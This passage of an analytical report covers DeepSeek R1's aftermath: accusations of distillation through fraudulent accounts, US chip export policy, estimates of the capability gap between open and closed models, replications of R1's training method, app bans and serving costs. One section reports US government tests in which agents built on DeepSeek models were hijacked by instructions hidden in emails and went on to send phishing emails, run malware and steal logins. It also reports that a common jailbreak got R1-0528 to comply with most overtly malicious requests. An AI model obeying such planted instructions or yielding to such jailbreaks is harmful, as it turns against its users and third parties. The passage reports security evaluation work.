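Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. According to Anthropic, they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers against a set of criteria, and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy a censor.

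A set of 150,000 exchanges could be useful for training a particular skill, even though it is tiny next to the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's main training. Training R1's distilled models took only about 800,000 samples, roughly five times as many. However, Anthropic does not connect these exchanges to R1, which is a better reason for caution than their small number.

Later commentary tends to treat the two periods as one. Just Security says the February disclosures made clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". This is reasonable as a statement about Chinese AI in 2026, but it is weak evidence about R1, which DeepSeek had finished by January 2025. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and others of distillation campaigns. He argued that the resulting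 models can seem comparable to American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. By then distillation had become a standard official explanation for cheap Chinese models, although the government had published little that anyone could use to measure its effect.

### What outsiders can verify

Proving that R1 owes its ability to American models would require showing that DeepSeek collected those models' answers, trained R1 on them, and got a better model as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of who used their services, which could help show whether DeepSeek collected the answers. Only DeepSeek has the training data, and only DeepSeek could measure the benefit, by training R1 again without the suspect samples.

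Published disclosures do not fill the gap. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek's statement about V3's data does not distinguish between material the company crawled from the web and datasets that others had compiled.

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that 74.2% of DeepSeek's output resembled ChatGPT's in style, according to Tech.co's *Study*. The resemblance could come from deliberate distillation, but it could equally come from the web pages DeepSeek trained on, which the company admits were full of OpenAI's answers.

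The University of Virginia researchers think it likely that DeepSeek used distillation from a model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They base this on incentives and on how easy the method is, and they think it is probably impossible to be certain whether a model's outputs were used. They propose distilling several known models into fresh ones to learn what traces each leaves, as a better test than comparing styles. They also consider it unlikely that anyone stole an American model's weights, since no other evidence points to it.

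The most likely account is therefore mixed. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its base model was trained on some text from OpenAI's models. Deliberate distillation is plausible for V3's training as an assistant. OpenAI says it has evidence that reasoning was extracted from its models, but it has not published enough for others to check. No public evidence suggests that distillation could account for R1-Zero, whose method DeepSeek described in detail.

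Such copying may or may not be unlawful. Anthropic complains that the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on use from China. The University of Virginia researchers call the acceptability and consequences of distillation "ambiguous". American developers are not in a strong position to object on principle because, as CyberScoop points out, OpenAI and others face lawsuits for training their models on other people's work without permission.

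### Why chip rules do not cover a model's answers

The chip rules apply to goods that a supplier can count and refuse to ship. When someone in China queries an American model, the chips stay in their data centre and only text crosses the border, but that text is a product of the computing that the rules are meant to deny. The American developer has already paid for the training, and the buyer pays only for the answer.

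Epoch AI puts o1's price in January 2025 at $60 per million output tokens. At that price, 800,000 answers as long as R1's training samples would have cost about $260,000, which is less than many companies spend on a few engineers. A set of answers that large can change what a model can do. However, the buyer would not have received o1's hidden reasoning, which Epoch AI suggests developers keep private to prevent others from training on it.

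Anthropic, by contrast, argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because people mistake copied abilities for proof that the controls have failed, and because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. The first point is fair to the extent that copying explains the results. The second depends on the method. A developer that uses Claude to grade a long run of reinforcement learning needs many chips for its own model, but training on finished answers takes far fewer. The entire final stage of V3's training took 5,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek's 512-chip cluster could have supplied that in about ten hours, and no plausible limit on chips would prevent training on that scale.

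The companies that sell the answers are better placed to act. Anthropic says it now looks for patterns typical of distillation, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares warning signs with other developers. It is also working on ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because customers and copiers both want clear, well-reasoned answers. Even good defences protect only models that stay on their makers' servers. They can't protect a downloaded copy of R1, which also shows the kind of reasoning that OpenAI hides in its own models.

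## How far R1 was behind the leading models, and whether the gap grew

DeepSeek released R1 soon after the American models it may have drawn on. The usual measure of this gap is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an open model that matches it. If chip controls work as Amodei expects, the gap should grow as Chinese developers run short of chips.

The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this definition to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge into one score. For each open model, he finds the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The lag measures how much later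 an open model reached a given score, not how far it trails the best closed model now.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Other estimates placed GLM-5.2 differently. Zhipu said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its skill at cyberattacks as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

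The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement. Developers pick which results to publish, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. Some tests have also become too easy to give a useful estimate of the lag. On a set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

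The size of the gap depends on which rival an open model is compared with, because models have different strengths. It may match one company's best model in mathematics but be well behind another's in programming.

Companies also keep some abilities private. OpenAI showed results from o3, its next reasoning model, a month before R1 came out, but customers could not use o3 until April 2025. A lag measured from release dates leaves out this wait. CAISI also tests American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which can reveal abilities that ordinary customers don't get.

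### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with several rivals in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. The table gives some results for R1, the December 2024 version of o1, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The figures are percentages except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School mathematics competition | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.0 |
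| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Codeforces rating | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 | 717 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2 | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 | 45.3 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.4 |

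R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close in programming contests. It was somewhat behind in science and far behind in factual recall.

DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself but took o1's from official reports, because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. Small differences between the two columns therefore mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is about a fifth of one question.

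CAISI later tested R1 and published the scores in an evaluation of another Chinese model (CAISI, 2025). R1 scored 72.6% on GPQA, close to DeepSeek's figure, but 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the number of tokens allowed. DeepSeek had used a method that does not require the model to work as an agent, and it acknowledged that R1 could not use tools. The lower score doesn't show that DeepSeek's figure was false, but R1's near-tie with o1 in software repair may depend on the set-up. CAISI did not publish a score for o1 that would settle this.

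### One month, four months or ten

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later. The full o1 came out on 5 December, 46 days before R1. The version of o1 in DeepSeek's table dates from 17 December, 34 days before R1.

The same table also supports much longer estimates of the lag. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored slightly below the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier, which a comparison with o1 alone would miss. On SimpleQA, it scored below the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was eight months old and got 38.2%.

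Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months is for a different pair of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3, the model underneath R1. He measured the gap between their training dates. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before. By release date the lag was about six months, since Sonnet first came out in June 2024 and V3 in December. He also thought Sonnet was still ahead on many tests, in which case V3 had not fully matched it. SemiAnalysis found a similar lag, judging that V3 matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

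Amodei agreed that R1 had "similar results" to o1, so his estimate is compatible with the shorter ones. DeepSeek was six months or more behind in building a general model, then added reasoning within one to four months of OpenAI, at a time when doing so was cheap. The longer figure is more informative about export controls because building the general model takes the most chips.

### The first US government tests

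CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It cannot be treated as neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". But CAISI published scores for each test, which others could try to reproduce.

CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. The scores below come from CAISI's December follow-up. V3.1 and GPT-5 were both released in August 2025, so comparing them is fair.

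| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek improved quickly in the seven months after R1, more than doubling its score on Cybench. It had nearly caught up with GPT-5 on general knowledge but was still far behind on cybersecurity tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, contrary to DeepSeek's reputation for being the cheapest.

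The security results were much worse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a job. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely as the leading American models to obey such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

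These weaknesses probably have little to do with a shortage of chips and more to do with how much effort a developer puts into safety training. Other Chinese developers have since done better. In CAISI's 2026 tests, no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, although American closed models withstood more attempts than GLM-5.2 did when CAISI tailored its attacks to each model.

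### The missing R2 and the arrival of V4

People expected DeepSeek to follow R1 with a model called R2 in the first half of 2025, but it released updates instead. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend only to run the model.

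This is some of the best evidence that access to American chips still mattered, but it is more about the quality of Chinese chips than a shortage of Nvidia's, since DeepSeek had Nvidia chips to fall back on. According to the newspaper, political encouragement to stop using Nvidia chips delayed the company by months.

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, arrived in April 2026, 15 months after R1. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

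CAISI calculated this from nine benchmarks with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as a question with difficulty *δ*. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

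That average combines very different results. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics test and trailed by only six points on GPQA. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private programming test, 46% to 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, and an estimated 32% to 71% on security challenges. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. But the estimate depends on equal weighting, and giving most of the weight to mathematics and science would produce a much shorter lag.

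### Kimi K3 and the gap in late 2026

Moonshot AI narrowed the gap further in July 2026 with Kimi K3. The company opened hosted access on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1. Taboga reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at release, which placed it third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and made it comparable to Opus 4.8. In the 35 benchmark comparisons Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 in 30, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Fable 5 in 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

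Government testers again found a larger gap in security work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint testing by the British and American institutes. In one test, K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A second test asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

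Epoch AI produces the most useful series of estimates because it scores many models on one combined index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models were three months behind the best closed ones on average, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, so points convert only roughly to months.

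Later estimates are in the same range. A September 2026 study by Mozilla put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model in cyber skills, six to seven months behind.

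| Date of estimate | Open model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best open models, average | 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open models, average | 4 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| August 2026 | Best open models, cyber only | 4–7 | Semafor, from the UK institute |
| September 2026 | Chinese open models | 4 | Tom's Hardware, from Mozilla |
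| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

The gap has probably been fairly steady since R1. Epoch AI's average rose by one month, too little to call a trend, and CAISI says the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Most of the difference between R1's one to four months and CAISI's eight comes from the tests used, so it isn't good evidence that the gap grew a lot. R1 looked closest on mathematics and coding contests, and V4 Pro was also close to the leaders on mathematics.

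The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When the leading models improve faster, being four months behind means a larger difference in what a model can do.

### Which chips China could buy

While the gap stayed about the same, American chip policy changed direction several times. The US government stopped unlicensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then questioned whether the chips were secure and discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold very few H20s to China in the following months.

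President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The next month, the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, about 6.7 times that of the H20. The original October 2022 rule would have barred it. Chinese customs held up imports at first because Beijing wanted companies to support domestic chipmakers.

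China's supply of chips since R1 has therefore depended on both the American and Chinese governments. The strictest American policy, which allowed neither H20s nor H200s, lasted about three months before the US government reversed it. After that, Chinese officials sometimes limited purchases themselves.

### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek had more success running its models on Chinese chips than training them. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 and said the system was already handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation, during which requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds, then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user.

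Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but most of the input was cached, so the system could reuse work it had already done on the same text. The figures also leave out how many chips DeepSeek used and what they cost, and a provider can give each user a fast reply with slower chips if it uses enough of them. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports DeepSeek's own conclusion that Ascend could serve models "at the highest standards". The released software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not committed itself to Huawei alone.

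Training a model is harder than serving it to customers because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, constantly exchanging data. DeepSeek plans to try again with Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites a report in the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily based on several industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the Ascend 950 would be the main hardware. DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future chips, according to two people quoted in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. As of December 2026, DeepSeek had shown that it could serve customers on Chinese hardware, but not that it could train a leading model on it.

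### How the early predictions fared

Amodei's forecast that soon only a few companies would be able to build good reasoning models looks wrong. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all had near-frontier reasoning models by the summer of 2026, after the leading companies had greatly increased their spending. He may have been right that R1 appeared when catching up was unusually easy, since no outside estimate of a later Chinese model's lag is as short as the few weeks between o1 and R1.

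He seems to have been more accurate about chips. If the leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting are correct, the leading American companies' chip advantage over DeepSeek had grown from the two- or threefold he gave to about twentyfold by May 2026, though DeepSeek's limited money explains part of this.

These two results complicate the case for export controls. At the growth rate that CSIS cites, a twentyfold chip shortage should mean a lag of about 14 months, but CAISI put V4 Pro only eight months behind, one of the longest estimates from outside testers. Either the chip ratio is exaggerated, the tests understate the American lead, or Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage.

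Distillation is one such way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, chip controls alone cannot preserve a long lead while the leading developers sell access to their models, though a short lag does not prove that chips are unimportant. The public version of the report does not include enough information to calculate how many months distillation saves.

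Heim correctly predicted that China would keep making good models. He also expected fewer of them, but the evidence so far is against that. In late 2025 CAISI described "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the domestic frontier. There is more support for his expectation that Chinese companies would struggle to serve as many users. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers after K3's release because demand exceeded its capacity. K3 also generated only 33 tokens a second, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its size is part of the reason, but a company with plenty of chips could have added more chips to speed it up.

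Allen's forecast that the American lead would not exceed a year or two has held, but it would also have held if the export controls had done nothing. Reports that Chinese companies bought banned B300s do not show whether the total came close to a million chips, a number that Amodei thought might be hard to smuggle.

### What changing rules do to the evidence

None of the models discussed here gives a clean test of strict chip controls, because there has not been a strict and lasting embargo. R1 depended on hardware that DeepSeek could buy before October 2023. V3.1 came out in August 2025, four months after the United States stopped unlicensed H20 sales and a month after Nvidia said it had been promised licences. By the time V4 and K3 appeared, the United States had agreed to license H200s, and some developers could also use smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. K3 therefore cannot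 be used to prove that a strict and lasting embargo would fail.

Defenders of the controls can't claim the remaining gap as a success either. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they have more money as well as more chips. The lag of four to eight months may be due to the controls, or it might have been much the same without them.

The record is better evidence about the policy that governments carried out. Over almost two years, a mix of restrictions, exceptions, reversals and imperfect enforcement did not produce the widening gap that Amodei predicted. Supporters who respond by calling for stricter enforcement would have to explain why future administrations would be more consistent. The administration that made the H20 decision reversed it within months.

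V5 could be a more informative test. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Ascend chips and stays within about eight months of the leading models, American suppliers will have much less control over the training of Chinese models. If the training runs fail again and DeepSeek returns to Nvidia, as it reportedly did with R2, Chinese developers will still depend on chips that the United States can withhold.

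## Where the weights went and what it takes to run them

After January 2025, R1's weights spread through downloads, and other developers repeated its training method on their own models, some without using R1's files. Each copy still needs chips to run, but the number depends on how many people it serves.

### Downloads and descendants

Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, has the best public record of where R1's weights went. By 17 September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from the site 10.9 million times, making it the most popular open-weight model there at that point, according to Scientific American. Developers began altering R1 almost at once, and by late January 2025 they had uploaded more than 500 models made from it, according to Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face.

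Developers also built new models from the distilled versions of R1. The Agentica Project made DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on about 40,000 competition problems. Skywork did something similar with the 32-billion-parameter version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the projects that followed R1.

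R1 was also part of a wider move towards Chinese models. Stanford HAI reports that Chinese developers slightly overtook American ones in Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and that Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded model family that September. By November 2026, two US House committee chairs were citing a much higher figure for the Chinese share, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a small news site.

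| Period | Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To late January 2025 | Models made from R1 on Hugging Face | More than 500 | Delangue |
| To 17 September 2025 | Downloads of R1 from Hugging Face | 10.9 million | Scientific American |
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Share of Hugging Face downloads | China 17.1%, US 15.8% | Stanford HAI |
| September 2025 | Share of new derivative models on Hugging Face that build on Chinese ones | 63% | Stanford HAI |
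| Year before the November 2026 House report | Chinese share of downloads on the leading open-model site | 41% | Bot Mutiny, from the House report |

The rise from 17.1% to 41% may partly reflect different ways of counting.

A download count measures requests for files, not the number of users or how much they use a model. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts a new server, and many people try a model once and delete it. Running all 10.9 million downloads of R1 at once, each on its own eight-chip server, would have taken 87 million chips, far more than existed. The count also misses much of a model's use, because a company can download it once and offer it to millions of customers, and the site does not record copies passed between colleagues. Stanford HAI stresses that no central source has complete information.

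The download count is better evidence on whether anyone could recall R1. If only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, about 10,900 copies would still exist, and nobody has listed where they are.

### How other groups repeated the training

Without DeepSeek's training data, anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to gather their own problems to train on and fill in missing details. Several groups did so within weeks.

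Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were among the fastest to reproduce the way R1-Zero learned. Their 3-billion-parameter model, TinyZero, learned a puzzle from the television game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The training cost less than $30. The Independent's headline, "DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game", overstates the result, because TinyZero learned only one puzzle this way and had nothing like R1's general ability.

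Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese developer StepFun and Tsinghua University, ran a much stronger test in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. DeepSeek had tried its method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as well as on V3, so the team started from the same Qwen model and compared results. They collected about 129,000 problems and gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. At each step the model wrote 64 answers to each of 128 problems, for a total of nearly 10 million answers over 1,200 steps.

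Open-Reasoner-Zero beat DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B on a mathematics competition, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions. It needed a tenth as many training steps, although a step in one project may involve more work than a step in the other. The project used an older learning algorithm than DeepSeek's and dropped the reward for format, so DeepSeek's exact recipe was not essential. Unlike DeepSeek, the project published its training data as well as its code and weights.

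Most early attempts used Qwen models, which made the results harder to interpret. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that these models already tended to follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning, so they tried reinforcement learning on ten models from several families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A small model outside the Qwen family began to recheck its reasoning during training, which makes it less likely that the method works only on Qwen.

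Other groups took the easier route of training on R1's answers. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project planned three steps: reproducing the distilled models, then R1-Zero, then the full training sequence (*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, 2025). Within a week, the team had rerun DeepSeek's distilled models on a mathematics test and come close to the published scores. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 91.8%, against a published 92.8% (Hugging Face, *Open-R1*). In May 2025 the team finished the first step with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 of R1's worked answers. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* describes this model as equal in reasoning to DeepSeek's own distilled model. The team has not announced completing the other two steps.

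The survey by Zhang and colleagues lets readers compare several such projects at the same size, 32 billion parameters. All the models below come from the Qwen2.5 family, though some teams started from a version further trained to follow instructions.

| Project | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
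| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

Two outside teams matched DeepSeek within about 100 days, one using a tenth of the data. Training on a thousand carefully chosen examples was enough to reach more than three-quarters of DeepSeek's score. These figures cover only competition mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues note that few of the teams reported checking whether their training data contained test questions.

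The replications also bear on the dispute about whether R1 copied its reasoning from OpenAI. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule this out, but he thought other laboratories' results showed that the recipe was probably good enough without it.

The ability to use the method at full size spread less easily. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that limits on computing had kept the great majority of studies to fairly small models. Its team, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and several universities, applied the R1-Zero method to a trillion-parameter model and published the results in July 2026, a year and a half after R1. The large model learned more from each example than one with 104 billion parameters and reached higher scores. A student could repeat the method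 for $30, but getting the most out of it still took a large company's hardware. The Berkeley and StepFun teams also relied on base models that Alibaba had already paid to train.

### Bans on the app

While developers were copying the weights, governments were restricting DeepSeek's app and website.

| Place | Date | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. |
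| Taiwan | January 2025 | The government told its agencies not to use DeepSeek. |
| Australia | February 2025 | The government banned DeepSeek from its systems and devices. |
| South Korea | February to April 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app after the privacy regulator intervened. |
| United States | From January 2025 | The Navy and NASA barred staff from using it, and Texas banned it from state government devices. |

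Most of these measures bound only public employees. Italy's went furthest, since it applied to the whole population.

The main concern was where the data went. CyberScoop reports that the House Select Committee on the CCP called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Questions typed into the app go to DeepSeek's servers. A regulator can order the company to stop handling that text, Apple or Google can remove the app from their stores, and a government can block the website on its own networks.

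None of this affects a copy on someone else's server. If a hospital in Milan downloads R1 and runs it on its own servers, DeepSeek receives none of the questions, so an order to DeepSeek doesn't affect the hospital's use of the model.

Italians did not need their own hardware to run R1. Microsoft added the model to its Azure cloud service on 29 January 2025, the day before the Italian order, and Amazon offered it to cloud customers on 30 January. Microsoft sold access to the model but did not let its own employees use DeepSeek's app. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that May that the ban was due to concerns about data and propaganda.

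Banning the DeepSeek app is largely consistent with letting people run the model locally, because the ban addresses data going to China and a local copy also removes most of that problem. The bans would have failed only if governments had meant them to keep out the model itself. To do that, governments would have to forbid people to run it and then find out who was doing so.

### One copy on one server

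Whether a computer can run a model depends first on memory, because the weights have to be loaded before it can answer anything. DeepSeek trained R1's base model mostly in 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each. The sum is therefore simple:

671 billion parameters × 1 byte = 671 gigabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight chips, or 1,128 gigabytes. The weights fit with 457 gigabytes left over, some of which the server uses to store the conversations in progress. At the 70 kilobytes per token that DeepSeek's engineers reported for V3, 457 gigabytes would hold about 6.5 million tokens, or about 50 very long conversations of 128,000 tokens each. The real number is lower because the software also needs room.

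A server with eight of the older H800s, at 80 gigabytes each, has 640 gigabytes of memory. That is slightly too little for R1's weights, so an operator needs a second server or has to compress them. Eight H20s, at 96 gigabytes each, have 768 gigabytes, enough to run the whole of R1 on one server, and Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China in January 2025.

The cost is modest for an organisation. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists a retail rental price of $2.05 an hour for each chip, so renting eight for a year costs about $144,000.

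The distilled models need far less. Many users shrink the weights further by storing each in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | Memory at half a byte | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion) | 671 GB | 336 GB | Server with eight large AI chips |
| Distilled Llama (70 billion) | 70 GB | 35 GB | One data-centre chip |
| Distilled Qwen (32 billion) | 32 GB | 16 GB | Powerful desktop or high-end laptop |
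| Distilled Qwen (7 billion) | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | Ordinary laptop with 16 GB |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB | Almost any laptop |

The 7-billion-parameter model is much weaker than R1 at most things, but it scored 55.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best hosted models of the previous autumn. Rules on data-centre chips could not have kept that skill off people's laptops.

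### Serving a million people, or a billion

A service for the public needs many more chips because thousands of people want answers at the same moment. DeepSeek published figures from its own service that allow a rough estimate of how many. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each server of eight H800s generated 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. At that rate, one chip can generate about 160 million tokens a day.

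If each user receives 10,000 tokens a day, such as five answers of 2,000 tokens including the model's reasoning, one chip can serve 16,000 users. A million users need 63 chips and a billion need 63,000.

This estimate is too low, because some chips have to read the users' questions and none is busy all the time. DeepSeek's totals for 24 hours in late February 2025 reflect both factors. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of the company's post, reports 168 billion tokens of output from an average of 226.75 servers, or about 1,070 tokens a second for each chip. The service needed 278 servers at its busiest, 23% above the average, so the estimate should include a similar margin.

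| Assumption | Chips for 1 million users | Chips for 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens a day, every chip writing constantly | 63 | 63,000 |
| With reading and idle time | 108 | 108,000 |
| With a 23% margin for peaks | 132 | 132,000 |
| The same, at 100,000 tokens a day | 1,320 | 1.32 million |

The last row is closer to what someone might use if a model acting as an agent spent hours writing and checking code for them.

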